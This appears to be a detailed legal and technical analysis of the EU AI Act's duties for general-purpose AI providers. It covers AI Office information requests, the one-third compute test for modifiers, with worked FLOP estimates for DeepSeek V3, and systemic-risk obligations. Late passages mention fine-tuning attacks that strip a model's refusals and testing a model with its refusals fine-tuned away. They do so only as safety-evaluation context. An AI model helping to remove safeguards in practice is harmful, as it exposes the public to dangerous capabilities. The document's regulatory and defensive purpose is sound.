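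A host that adds a chat page plausibly supplies an AI system. That would make it an integrator, so the exclusion rule would apply to it directly. The safest choice for a cloud company is not to offer an excluded model to EU customers.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information to model providers. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which was a Saturday. Mätzler is more likely to be right because his firm represents model providers in the EU and has followed the AI Office's supervision directly.

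The Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). A spokesman told MLex, a regulatory news service, that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, gives figures from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. She said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq's article gives more than 30 for the copyright group alone, which doesn't fit her figures and may be the total for both groups.

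Virkkunen confirmed to TVN24 that Chinese companies were among the recipients of the requests. TVN24 names OpenAI and Anthropic but none of the Chinese companies, and Virkkunen didn't name the recipients when she announced the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies and gave DeepSeek as an example. DeepSeek is therefore a plausible recipient, but the Fortune report doesn't show that the AI Office wrote to it.

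The safety questions covered protection of the models, evaluation by outside experts and monitoring after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent guidance on carrying out the outside evaluations. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. An open-source developer in China could easily fit that description, because the open-source exemption doesn't remove the duty to publish the summary.

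The August 2027 deadline for older models probably applies to DeepSeek's summary for R1. It applies to Moonshot's summary for Kimi K3 only if K3 counts as a later version of a model that was on the EU market before August 2025.

The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information", which could mislead a foreign developer into treating them as optional. According to Mondaq's article, companies don't have to answer simple requests about certain AI systems, but Article 91 lets the Commission require model providers to supply documents and other information, with a deadline and a warning about fines. The Commission can also penalise a company for refusing a request, even if the company has broken no other rule. Mätzler reads the letters as a sign that the AI Office now expects foreign providers to have appointed a representative and prepared their documents.

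### When the developer doesn't answer

If a developer ignores a request or sends too little information, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists access to models for this purpose among the AI Office's new powers. The AI Office needs little help from the developer to evaluate an open-weight model, because it can download the weights, run them on its own or rented machines, and test, for example, how much the model helps with a cyberattack. With a closed model, it could buy API access like any other customer, but the developer could cut off that access.

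Testing can't replace all of the developer's answers. It won't show whether the developer respected copyright when collecting the training data, or how well the developer protects unreleased weights against theft.

Companies that build systems on a model can also supply information. Article 89(2) gives them the right to complain about the model's provider, as long as they give reasons, and the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for them. A European integrator that can't get documentation from a Chinese developer could use that channel. It's unclear whether a company that only hosts the model has the same right, but it can still write to the AI Office.

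Under Article 93, the AI Office can ask a provider to reduce a model's risks or recall the model from the market. A developer that serves a closed model from its own computers can comply with a recall by refusing EU customers. If the developer doesn't comply, the AI Office can fine it, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no assets in the EU.

To recall R1, DeepSeek could delete the open weights from Hugging Face, but AWS, Microsoft and thousands of other users would keep their copies. The MIT licence gives DeepSeek no obvious way to make them stop using the model. Moonshot might have more control over a host that has signed a contract with it, because it could threaten to end the contract. In both cases, the host is the company that can switch the model off for its European customers.

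The AI Office probably cannot order a host to withdraw a model. The European Commission describes Article 93 as a power to request measures "from providers", and a host of someone else's model normally isn't one. A recall achieves very little if every host is allowed to keep selling the model, so there is a good case for giving the AI Office power over hosts. But that is only weak evidence that it already has this power, since the description mentions only providers. The AI Office could order DeepSeek to ask hosts to withdraw R1, but the hosts could refuse.

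Regulators can sometimes act against the product instead. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model. It could therefore supervise DeepSeek's own chatbot as well as the model inside it. National authorities enforce the rules for most other systems, so a Spanish authority could investigate the Singaporean company's customer-service tool. Neither power clearly covers a cloud company that sells only API access to a model. If the developer did not respond, the AI Office would probably have to persuade the host to withdraw the model.

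## The EU's one-third compute test for modified models

A company that significantly modifies another company's general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of the modified version. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission considers a modification significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A company would have to train DeepSeek V3 on nearly five trillion more tokens to reach a third. The test is harder to apply if only the original developer knows how much compute the original model used, if several companies modify the model one after another, or if the modification consists mainly of reinforcement learning.

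### The principle and the indicative criterion

The one-third test comes from the European Commission's guidelines, not the AI Act itself. Under Recital 97 of the Act, modifying or fine-tuning a model can turn it into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the company doing this becomes a provider. The Commission cites the Blue Guide, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type.

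Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third figure is an "indicative criterion" for such a change. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, likewise calls significant change the "core materiality test" and the compute figure a "rule of thumb".

The one-third threshold doesn't have to decide every case. A company could use half the original compute to retrain a model on text it had already learned well, and change very little. Another could use a tenth and give the model a dangerous new ability. Under the guidelines, the AI Office could treat only the second company as a provider.

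The European Commission states the test more firmly in a list of common questions about the guidelines, where it writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Read literally, this makes the figure decisive, and the company that spent a tenth would not become a provider. But the Commission again calls the criterion indicative on its AI Act Service Desk.

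The guidelines are the better authority, because the list of questions is only a summary of them and says that each case needs its own assessment. A company that had relied on the firmer wording would still have a fair claim to leniency from the AI Office.

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025. The formally adopted version reportedly dates from 19 November 2025, with the number C(2025) 7719 final and different paragraph numbers, so citations by paragraph depend on the version used. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to both April and July 2026. The law firm probably wrote the wrong year rather than describing a later revision, because the thresholds it gives are the same and its July date is exactly a year after the original publication.

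A company that passes the one-third threshold becomes a provider only if it also places the modified model on the EU market. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential for a service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that heavily retrained a model to decide on loans in Spain could therefore be its provider, even if it used the model only internally.

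### Who modified the model

The test applies to companies that are separate from the original provider and aren't acting on its behalf. If Moonshot hired a contractor to fine-tune one of its Kimi models, the result would be another version of Moonshot's model, however much compute the contractor used.

Who counts as the modifier is less clear when a model is fine-tuned through an API. Some developers of closed models let customers upload examples, then train the model on those examples and give the customer access to the result. The customer chooses the data and pays for the training, but the developer keeps the new weights. The European Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases. Because the developer has that control, it has probably modified its own model, and the customer probably isn't a modifier.

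The Commission discusses only two candidates for legal responsibility, the original provider and a downstream company. When a customer fine-tunes an open-weight model on a cloud platform, the host is also involved. For example, if a bank fine-tunes DeepSeek's R1 through a cloud company's service, DeepSeek takes no part. The cloud company runs the training and stores the weights, while the bank supplies the data and decides what the model should learn.

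The bank is more likely than the cloud company to be the modifier. The Commission treats a company that commissions a model as its provider, and the same reasoning fits a modification. The bank's ability to download or delete the weights would support this, because it would show control over them. If the cloud company never lets the bank take the weights elsewhere, the cloud company has a stronger claim to control, though it still acts on the bank's orders. The cloud company would clearly be the modifier if it fine-tuned R1 on its own initiative and sold the result to all its customers.

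### Calculating the line for DeepSeek V3

The modifier next needs the training compute of the original model, which is approximately six operations per parameter for each training token. About two of these are for the forward pass, which computes a prediction, and about four are for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter.

DeepSeek V3 needs one correction, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model consists partly of many small sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but according to DeepSeek's published figures only 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

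$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A company that modifies V3 meets the Commission's criterion for becoming a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train V3, which is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Counting all 671 billion of V3's parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times the estimate from active parameters alone, and V3 would appear to be well above the threshold for systemic risk. The European Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for some dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Its more general method multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Inactive parameters perform no operations, so this method supports counting only the active ones.

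Now suppose a company fine-tunes all of V3's weights on one billion tokens, a fairly large dataset for this purpose. It uses

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{9} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP},$$

or about 0.007% of the original compute. It would need more than 4,900 times as much data to reach a third.

This kind of fine-tuning doesn't change the number of active parameters, so the company only has to compare token counts. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which puts the one-third threshold at about 4.9 trillion. Rakuten, which built its AI 3.0 model on V3, could quickly make this comparison if it wanted to offer the model in Europe.

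Many companies fine-tune with less compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The text still passes through the whole model, so this saves only about a third of the compute. A company using an adapter would reach the threshold for V3 after training on about 7.4 trillion tokens.

A modifier can also calculate its compute from its hardware. The Commission's formula is

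$$C = N \times L \times H \times U,$$

where *N* is the number of processors, *L* the time they ran in seconds, *H* their maximum speed in operations per second and *U* the share of that speed they actually achieved. In one of its examples, the Commission takes an Nvidia H100 processor to have a maximum speed of 989 trillion operations per second and assumes that training achieves half of that. At this rate, a modifier with 1,000 H100s would reach V3's line in about 26 days. Training with fewer digits of precision doesn't reduce the count, because the Commission counts all operations equally.

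### How exact the figures have to be

The European Commission accepts any estimation method as long as the company believes the result is accurate to within 30%. The company must also document its assumptions and how uncertain they are.

An error of 30% matters more in a ratio than in a single number. Suppose a modifier estimates that it used 25% of the original compute. If its own figure is 30% too low and its figure for the original is 30% too high, measured against each estimate, the true share is

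$$0.25 \times \frac{1.3}{0.7} \approx 46\%.$$

If the errors were reversed, the true share would be about 13%. When both figures are this uncertain, a modifier can be sure its share is under one-third only if its estimate is below about 18%, and sure it is over one-third only if its estimate is above about 62%.

The guidelines don't cover the cases in between. Since the Commission asks for a best estimate, a company that estimated 25% in good faith and kept its calculations should be able to rely on that number. A company that reached 32% by choosing every assumption in its own favour would be in a much weaker position.

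### What counts as training compute

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it is cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table shows how the European Commission treats the main kinds of work in the cumulative count.

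| Work | Included in cumulative compute? |
|---|---|
| Training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that the company keeps private | Yes, including data it later discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other weights that the company merges into the model | Yes |
| Training the larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller one learns from | No |
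| Training a separate model to score outputs | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments whose results the company discards | No |

Synthetic data is training data generated by a program, often an AI model. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the company needed all of them to find the best ones. If the data is public, the compute used to generate it doesn't count, because nobody can easily tell such data from the rest of the internet. A company close to the one-third threshold could therefore lower its compute figure by publishing its dataset.

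Distillation combines two of these rules. Suppose a company uses R1 to write 10 billion tokens of worked solutions, keeps them private and trains an existing model with 8 billion parameters on them. R1's training doesn't count. Generating the solutions takes only forward passes through R1's 37 billion active parameters, or about 7.4 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the small model on them takes another 4.8 × 10^20. If the small model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, the distillation would use less than 0.2% of the compute that went into its original training.

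If the company instead trained a new small model from random weights, it would be the model's developer rather than a modifier. The usual test for a general-purpose model would apply, and that test doesn't compare the company's compute with anyone else's.

The test is harder to apply to merged models. Some developers average the weights of two models with the same structure, which takes almost no compute but can combine some of their abilities. The Commission counts the compute used to train both models toward the merged model's cumulative compute. It doesn't say whether a company that merges another firm's model into its base model has "used" that firm's compute for the modification.

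The guidelines refer to compute used *for the modification*, which more naturally means the work of turning one model into another than the earlier training of the models being merged. On that reading, a merge uses almost no compute, and the company becomes a provider only if the merged model is significantly different. If the earlier training counted too, merging two models trained with equal compute would be a modification using 100% of the original's training compute, and someone could become a provider in an afternoon on a home computer. The first reading seems better, especially because many merged models share the same base, and adding up their full training compute would count the base twice.

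The cumulative count also creates a gap for models just below the systemic-risk threshold, because a modification can push them over it while staying under one third of the original compute. Suppose the original model used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24, about 31% of the original. The Commission counts the training behind any weights that a company starts from, so the modified model's total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

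The one-third criterion can suggest that a modifier isn't a provider even when the Act presumes that the modified model poses a systemic risk. This can happen whenever the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because a modification that uses less than a third of that compute can still bring the total above the Act's threshold of 10^25. Under the principle behind the criterion, a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's systemic risk. Moving a model into the stricter category looks like such a change, so the AI Office would have good grounds for treating the modifier as the provider, even if the modification used only 31% of the original compute.

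### When the original compute is unknown

A modifier may be unable to find out how much compute was used to train the original model. The AI Act requires providers to record this figure in their documentation for the authorities. Providers must also prepare separate documentation for integrators, but the European Commission's summary of it doesn't mention compute. The open-source exemption can exempt providers from preparing either set of documentation.

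The European Commission therefore provides fallbacks, which replace the original's compute with a legal threshold:

- If the original is a model with systemic risk, the line is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- Otherwise the line is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

The fallbacks apply only if the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. An open-weight model's published files show its number of parameters, so usually the only missing figure is the number of training tokens. A modifier has good reason to try hard to find it, because the fallback threshold is nearly always stricter than one-third of the original model's actual compute.

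| Original model | Original compute (FLOP) | A real third | Fallback | Effect of the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, if its compute were unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 33 times stricter |
| Invented model without systemic risk | 5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 50 times stricter |
| Invented model with systemic risk | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 times stricter |
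| Invented model that the Commission designated as having systemic risk | 5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Twice as lenient |

If V3's training data were secret, a modifier could reach the fallback threshold after about 150 billion tokens instead of 4.9 trillion. That is a lot of text for fine-tuning, but a well-funded company might use that much to teach a model a new language.

The two fallbacks oddly set a stricter limit for modifying less powerful models. If a model used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP and its developer kept the figure secret, modifiers would have to stay below 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If it used slightly more and counted as a model with systemic risk, they could use 100 times as much compute. A modifier who doesn't know the original's compute may not know which category the model is in.

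The Future of Life Institute's overview gives the fallback thresholds as if they always applied. These are a third of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk. A company that followed the overview would wrongly think it had become V3's provider after modifying the model with 1% of its original compute.

The higher fallback may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), relying on an internal note seen by MLex, reports that the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year. If the Commission raised the threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the fallback for models in that category would rise tenfold. Modifiers who know how much compute the original model used would still compare their own with a third of that amount.

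### Why the line depends on the original model

The Commission's 2025 consultation draft set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP at which a modifier would become a provider, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. A modifier of V3 would have reached it by training on about 15 billion tokens. Under the final guidelines, a modifier of V3 can use more than 300 times as much compute before becoming a provider.

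The European Commission says it switched to a relative threshold because large models take more compute to modify. Training on a given amount of text takes more compute if the model has more parameters. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP for V3, but less than a quarter of that for a dense model with 8 billion parameters. Under a fixed threshold, a company modifying V3 would therefore become a provider after training on much less data than a company modifying the smaller model.

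A relative threshold treats models equally regardless of their number of parameters, as the Commission wanted, but it treats them differently depending on how long they were trained. If one developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens and another trains a model of the same size on 15 trillion, a modifier can use about 670 billion tokens on the first before reaching the one-third threshold, and 5 trillion on the second.

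The Commission makes modifiers responsible at this level of compute because it expects such modifications to change the model enough that regulators and integrators need to know about them. The modifier has probably also used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the Commission thinks the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen how such an extensive modification would change that risk.

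These reasons depend on compute being a reasonable sign of how much a model has changed, which is disputable. The Commission calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and accepts that few modifications may meet it now. It expects more to meet it as companies spend more on modifying models, and says its approach may change. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the guidelines as a good first step but says it is still uncertain when a modifier becomes a provider in practice.

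### Several modifiers in a row

Suppose three companies modify V3 in turn. Each takes the previous company's version, trains it further using 10^24 FLOP and publishes the result. Each company's training equals about 30% of V3's original training compute, so none reaches the one-third threshold. But the final model has had 3 × 10^24 FLOP of additional training, about 91% of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3.

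The guidelines have no rule for adding up modifications by different companies, and someone applying them could count in three ways:

- Each company compares its own compute with V3's. All three are at about 30%, and none is a provider.
- Each company compares its own compute with everything that went into the version it received. The second company is then at about 23% and the third at 19%, so the line gets harder to reach with every modification.
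- Each company adds the earlier modifications to its own. The second company passes a third and becomes a provider.

The wording supports comparing each company's own compute with V3's. The criterion refers to "the modification" by a downstream modifier and to "the original model", and a company that trained for only one of the three stages hasn't carried out the others. Adding up all the modifications would also make the second company responsible for someone else's work, possibly done without its knowledge.

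Once a company in the chain becomes a provider, it is right to compare the next company's compute with that of the version it received. If the first company had spent 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 61% of V3's compute, its version would probably be a new model with a new provider. The next company would then be modifying that new model and could reasonably use the model's total compute as the baseline.

On the most natural reading of the rules, most of the changes to the final model may be nobody's responsibility. The law firm Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that smaller modifications comply. The firm thinks the implied answer is the original provider, even though it had no part in those modifications. It also warns that fine-tuning on new data can change a model's biases and risks without anyone updating the documentation.

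That answer might be tolerable for one small modification, but it works badly here because it makes DeepSeek responsible for three rounds of training that it didn't carry out and may not know about. The Commission relieves the original provider of responsibility for very large modifications partly because the provider can't foresee their effects on systemic risk. DeepSeek could hardly foresee the effects of three successive modifications by strangers any better.

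The AI Office can use the principle to close part of this gap. If the third company's training gave the model a significant new capability, that company could be the provider at 30%. The principle doesn't help if none of the companies' changes was significant by itself. To cover that case, the Commission would have to add a rule to the guidelines, such as requiring the company whose modification brings the total above a third to document the changes it knows about.

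Companies that work together should be treated differently. If one firm paid three contractors to carry out the three stages, the AI Office should add the stages together, because the firm had the whole modification done on its behalf. It should also add the two amounts together when a company uses compute equal to 20% of the original model's training compute in January and another 20% in June. The Commission counts an original provider's later versions as the same model, and there is no good reason to let a modifier restart the count with every release.

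### Heavy reinforcement learning on an open model

Reinforcement learning is the most likely way for a company modifying a model to exceed the one-third threshold, because the company can run it for a long time without collecting trillions of tokens of new text. But the compute used to generate the model's attempts at tasks may not count toward the threshold.

Suppose a company that makes a coding tool takes V3 and has it attempt programming problems. Automated tests grade the attempts, and the company trains the model on the most useful ones. Over the whole project the model writes 20 trillion tokens, and the company trains on 2 trillion of them. Writing takes only the forward pass, so the compute is

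$$\begin{aligned}
\text{attempts:}\quad & 2 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (20 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{24}\\
\text{training:}\quad & 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.4 \times 10^{23}.
\end{aligned}$$

The attempts and the training together use about 59% of V3's original compute, but the training alone uses only about 14%. The company therefore meets the one-third criterion only if the compute used for the attempts counts.

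V3 is below the systemic-risk threshold, and so is the modified model, even with all of the new compute added. For models below that threshold, the European Commission's guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The guidelines mention generating private training data separately, as part of the cumulative count for systemic risk. This suggests that generating data isn't part of the narrower count, and that the company is at 14%.

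The argument for also counting the compute used for attempts in reinforcement learning is that the company can't calculate an update until the model has made an attempt, so the attempt contributes directly to the update. Some support for this broader count also comes from the Service Desk, where the European Commission describes even the 10^23 threshold for ordinary general-purpose models in terms of cumulative compute. The guidelines' two definitions still favour the narrower count, but not strongly enough for a company to rely on it when deciding whether to launch a product.

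If the company trained on all 20 trillion tokens, the dispute would no longer matter, because the training alone would take about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 135% of V3's compute, which is well above the one-third threshold.

Even at 14%, the company would have to consider the principle. If V3 could only complete short programming exercises, and the modified version could work through a large software project by itself, its capabilities would have changed significantly. Under the firmer wording in the Commission's list of questions, the company would not count as the provider because it used less than a third of the compute, but under the guidelines the AI Office could reasonably treat it as one.

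Suppose a company used three times V3's original compute for reinforcement learning, with the same small share going to updates as in the example above. The updates alone would amount to about 69% of V3's compute, well over the one-third threshold. For systemic risk, the attempts and V3's own training also count, bringing the total to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company would therefore become the provider of a model above the systemic-risk threshold, even though the open model it started with was below it.

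## What a modifier must do once it counts as a provider

A company that becomes a provider by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has fairly light duties. It must document its own changes and account for the data it added. If the modified model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the European Commission within two weeks and assess the dangers of the whole model, including abilities that came from the original developer's training. This assessment is hard to do well without the developer's training data and test results.

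### Modifying an ordinary model

Under recital 109 of the AI Act, a modifier's obligations "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning". Recitals don't impose duties themselves, but the European Commission has adopted this limit in its guidelines.

Suppose a company trains DeepSeek V3 on six trillion more tokens, mostly Japanese text, enough to pass the one-third threshold, and offers the result in the EU. The company must document for the authorities and for integrators what it changed and where the new data came from. Its copyright policy and public summary must cover the six trillion tokens it added, but not the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3.

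The public summary must follow a Commission template. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's guide *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?*, the template requires a provider that scraped data from the internet to list the top 10% of domains by volume. The provider publishes the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If it trains the model on more data, it may have to update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change.

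Providers can prepare the technical documentation by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments for showing compliance with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories fill in a standard form covering details such as datasets, compute and energy use, and keep it for at least ten years.

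Recital 109 is written as though the original developer has already produced documentation that the modifier can add to. If V3 qualifies for the open-source exemption, DeepSeek may have written none. The company would then still have to describe its Japanese text in a supplement, but the recital's wording wouldn't require it to write the missing documentation for V3 itself.

The company could claim the exemption for its own version by releasing it on open-source terms, and would then need only the copyright policy and the summary. If it kept its version closed, it would have to document the modification even if DeepSeek never had to document V3.

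### Modifying a model that already had systemic risk

If the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that a significantly modified version has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. A company that has reserved enough processors to pass the one-third threshold may therefore have to notify before training finishes. The modifier reports its compute to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate.

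The modifier then has the systemic-risk duties in Article 55(1), on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security.

A modifier could argue that recital 109 also limits these duties, so that the modifier only has to assess the risk it added. The recital refers to the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models, a group that includes providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives this argument some support, because it says the duties for significant modifications are limited to documenting those modifications and mentions no exception.

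The guidelines favour full duties for modifiers of models with systemic risk. They apply the recital's limit to documentation, copyright and training data, and separately require these modifiers to meet the systemic-risk obligations. The Future of Life Institute reads them the same way. Full duties also make more sense, because risk often comes from combining old and new abilities. If the original model is strong in chemistry and a modifier trains it to operate laboratory equipment, assessing only the new skill would miss most of the danger.

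### When the modification takes a model over 10^25 FLOP

A modification can push a model over the systemic-risk threshold when the original was below it. The European Commission's section on modifiers doesn't discuss this case, but Article 51(2) covers it. Under that article, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its total compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, no matter how many companies contributed. The Commission counts the original developer's training toward that total.

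V3 starts at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a modifier can add about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP before the total reaches the threshold. The table assumes that all the added compute goes into updating the weights.

| Compute added to V3 (FLOP) | Compared with V3's original compute | Usual result for the modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.1 × 10^24 | Less than a third | Not a provider |
| 1.1 × 10^24 to 6.7 × 10^24 | Between a third and about double | Provider, with duties limited to the modification |
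| More than 6.7 × 10^24 | More than about double | Provider of a model with systemic risk |

A small increase in compute can therefore require a company to do a full risk assessment instead of only preparing documentation. A company that plans to add 8 × 10^24 FLOP knows before it starts that it will pass the threshold, so it should notify the Commission within two weeks of deciding to do so. A company that trains in stages has to keep a running total that includes V3's original compute.

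### Contesting the classification

The modifier can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risk. The most direct way is to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the modifier and asks for evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

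The comparison is with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard rises as models improve. A company that brought V3's training compute to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would have a decent case against the classification if the model's benchmark results were far behind those of the leading models. A company that retrained a model with systemic risk into a weaker, specialised one could also contest it.

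Safety measures won't help a modifier contest the classification, because the Commission treats a content filter as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The modifier's duties continue until the Commission tells it that its argument has succeeded. The modifier must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, for example because another round of training makes the model much more capable.

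### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter's minimum standard goes far beyond what the industry was doing when the Code appeared.

A modifier that signs the chapter must finish a written framework for managing systemic risks within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. It must then assess at least four dangers: loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It can release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it normally has to give the AI Office a report by the release date.

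The European Commission's Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents after a model's release. A signatory must report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

Under the Code, a signatory doesn't have to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This exemption may not cover a company that substantially improves an open-weight model and keeps the new weights private, because its version could be more capable than every public model. If the company publishes the weights, the security commitment ends.

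A modifier that doesn't sign the Code must show by other means that it complies with its obligations, for instance by comparing its measures with those in the Code. It can also expect more questions from the AI Office, including about modifications.

### What remains with the original developer

The original developer is still the provider of its own model. If that model has systemic risk, the developer must also consider some of what other companies might do to it. The Commission doesn't expect the developer to foresee the effects of modifications above the one-third threshold, which implies that it should foresee the effects of at least some smaller ones.

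The Code shows which ones matter most. A signatory's safeguards have to withstand fine-tuning attacks, in which someone uses a little extra training to make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. Such an attack can use a tiny fraction of the original compute, so the attacker would rarely become a provider. The European Commission also expects the developer's testers to be as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse the model. The developer should therefore test what a realistic attacker could achieve by fine-tuning, but it doesn't have to predict every project a well-funded laboratory might attempt.

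The safeguards must suit the way the developer releases the model. A company that offers fine-tuning only through an API can inspect customers' data and block suspicious jobs. It can't do either once it has published the weights, so it has to rely more on measures it can take beforehand, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or initially withholding the weights.

After release, the developer has to update its report to the AI Office if it has good reason to think that its argument that the risks are acceptable no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include further training that changes the model's capabilities, and serious incidents with a similar model. The Code doesn't specify whether training by another company counts. But if thousands of people download a version whose safeguards someone has removed, the developer can hardly keep relying on those safeguards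 in its report.

Signatories must also tell modifiers where to report serious incidents. But Orrick points out that the AI Act doesn't require modifiers to send information back to the original developer. Signatories therefore depend on modifiers to report voluntarily.

Orrick thinks the original developer remains responsible for modifications below the threshold. It suggests, based on the Blue Guide, that there may be an exception if the modifier sells the model under its own name. This exception fits the guidelines poorly, because a new name doesn't change the model significantly.

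### Assessing a model that another company trained

In the Code, the European Commission expects evaluators to have the information they need, including relevant training data, test sets and past results, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A modifier working from downloaded weights has some of this. It can study the model's internal calculations and fine-tune away the refusals to see what the model can do without them.

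A modifier can't reconstruct the original developer's training data from the weights. If the modified model does very well on a published biology test, the modifier can't easily tell whether the developer trained on the test's questions, in which case the score may reflect memory more than skill. Writing new questions helps, but a small company may have no biologists who can write good ones.

The modifier could run the same tests on the original model and on its own version. Comparing the results would show what its training changed, but not whether the original model's risks were acceptable.

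Under the Code, a signatory can skip independent outside evaluation for a particular risk if its model is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment with a report to the AI Office. The signatory's model must score no higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.

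This shortcut will help few modifiers. A signatory must know enough about the reference model's capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and must allow a wider safety margin for what it doesn't know. A modifier that significantly improved the model may also fail the benchmark condition. The shortcut is most useful for risks that the modification barely affected, such as cyberattacks when the model was fine-tuned on medical records.

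The AI Act gives modifiers only limited help in getting information from the original developer. According to the European Commission, the documentation for companies that build AI systems on the model covers the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected it. The Commission doesn't mention safety test results in its description. A modifier that republishes the weights without building an AI system may not be entitled to this documentation at all.

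Contracts could fill the gap, but the terms Orrick proposes mostly protect the original developer. They would require the modifier to report its changes promptly, supply documentation, allow audits and pay for updating the developer's disclosures. The modifier would also cover any fines the developer incurs because of the modifier's breach, and accept limits on how it may change the model.

A modifier should also ask for contract terms that bind the developer, especially to share its safety test results, describe the training data and warn the modifier promptly about incidents. Signatories of the Code recognise that cooperation with modifiers may involve agreements to share such information. A large customer negotiating a licence for a closed model might get these terms, unlike a company that downloaded R1.

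### Fines and deadlines

The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, and a modifier with €5 million in turnover could in theory be fined three times its turnover. Failing to notify is itself a ground for a fine. The Commission may reduce a fine if the company has carried out commitments under the Code.

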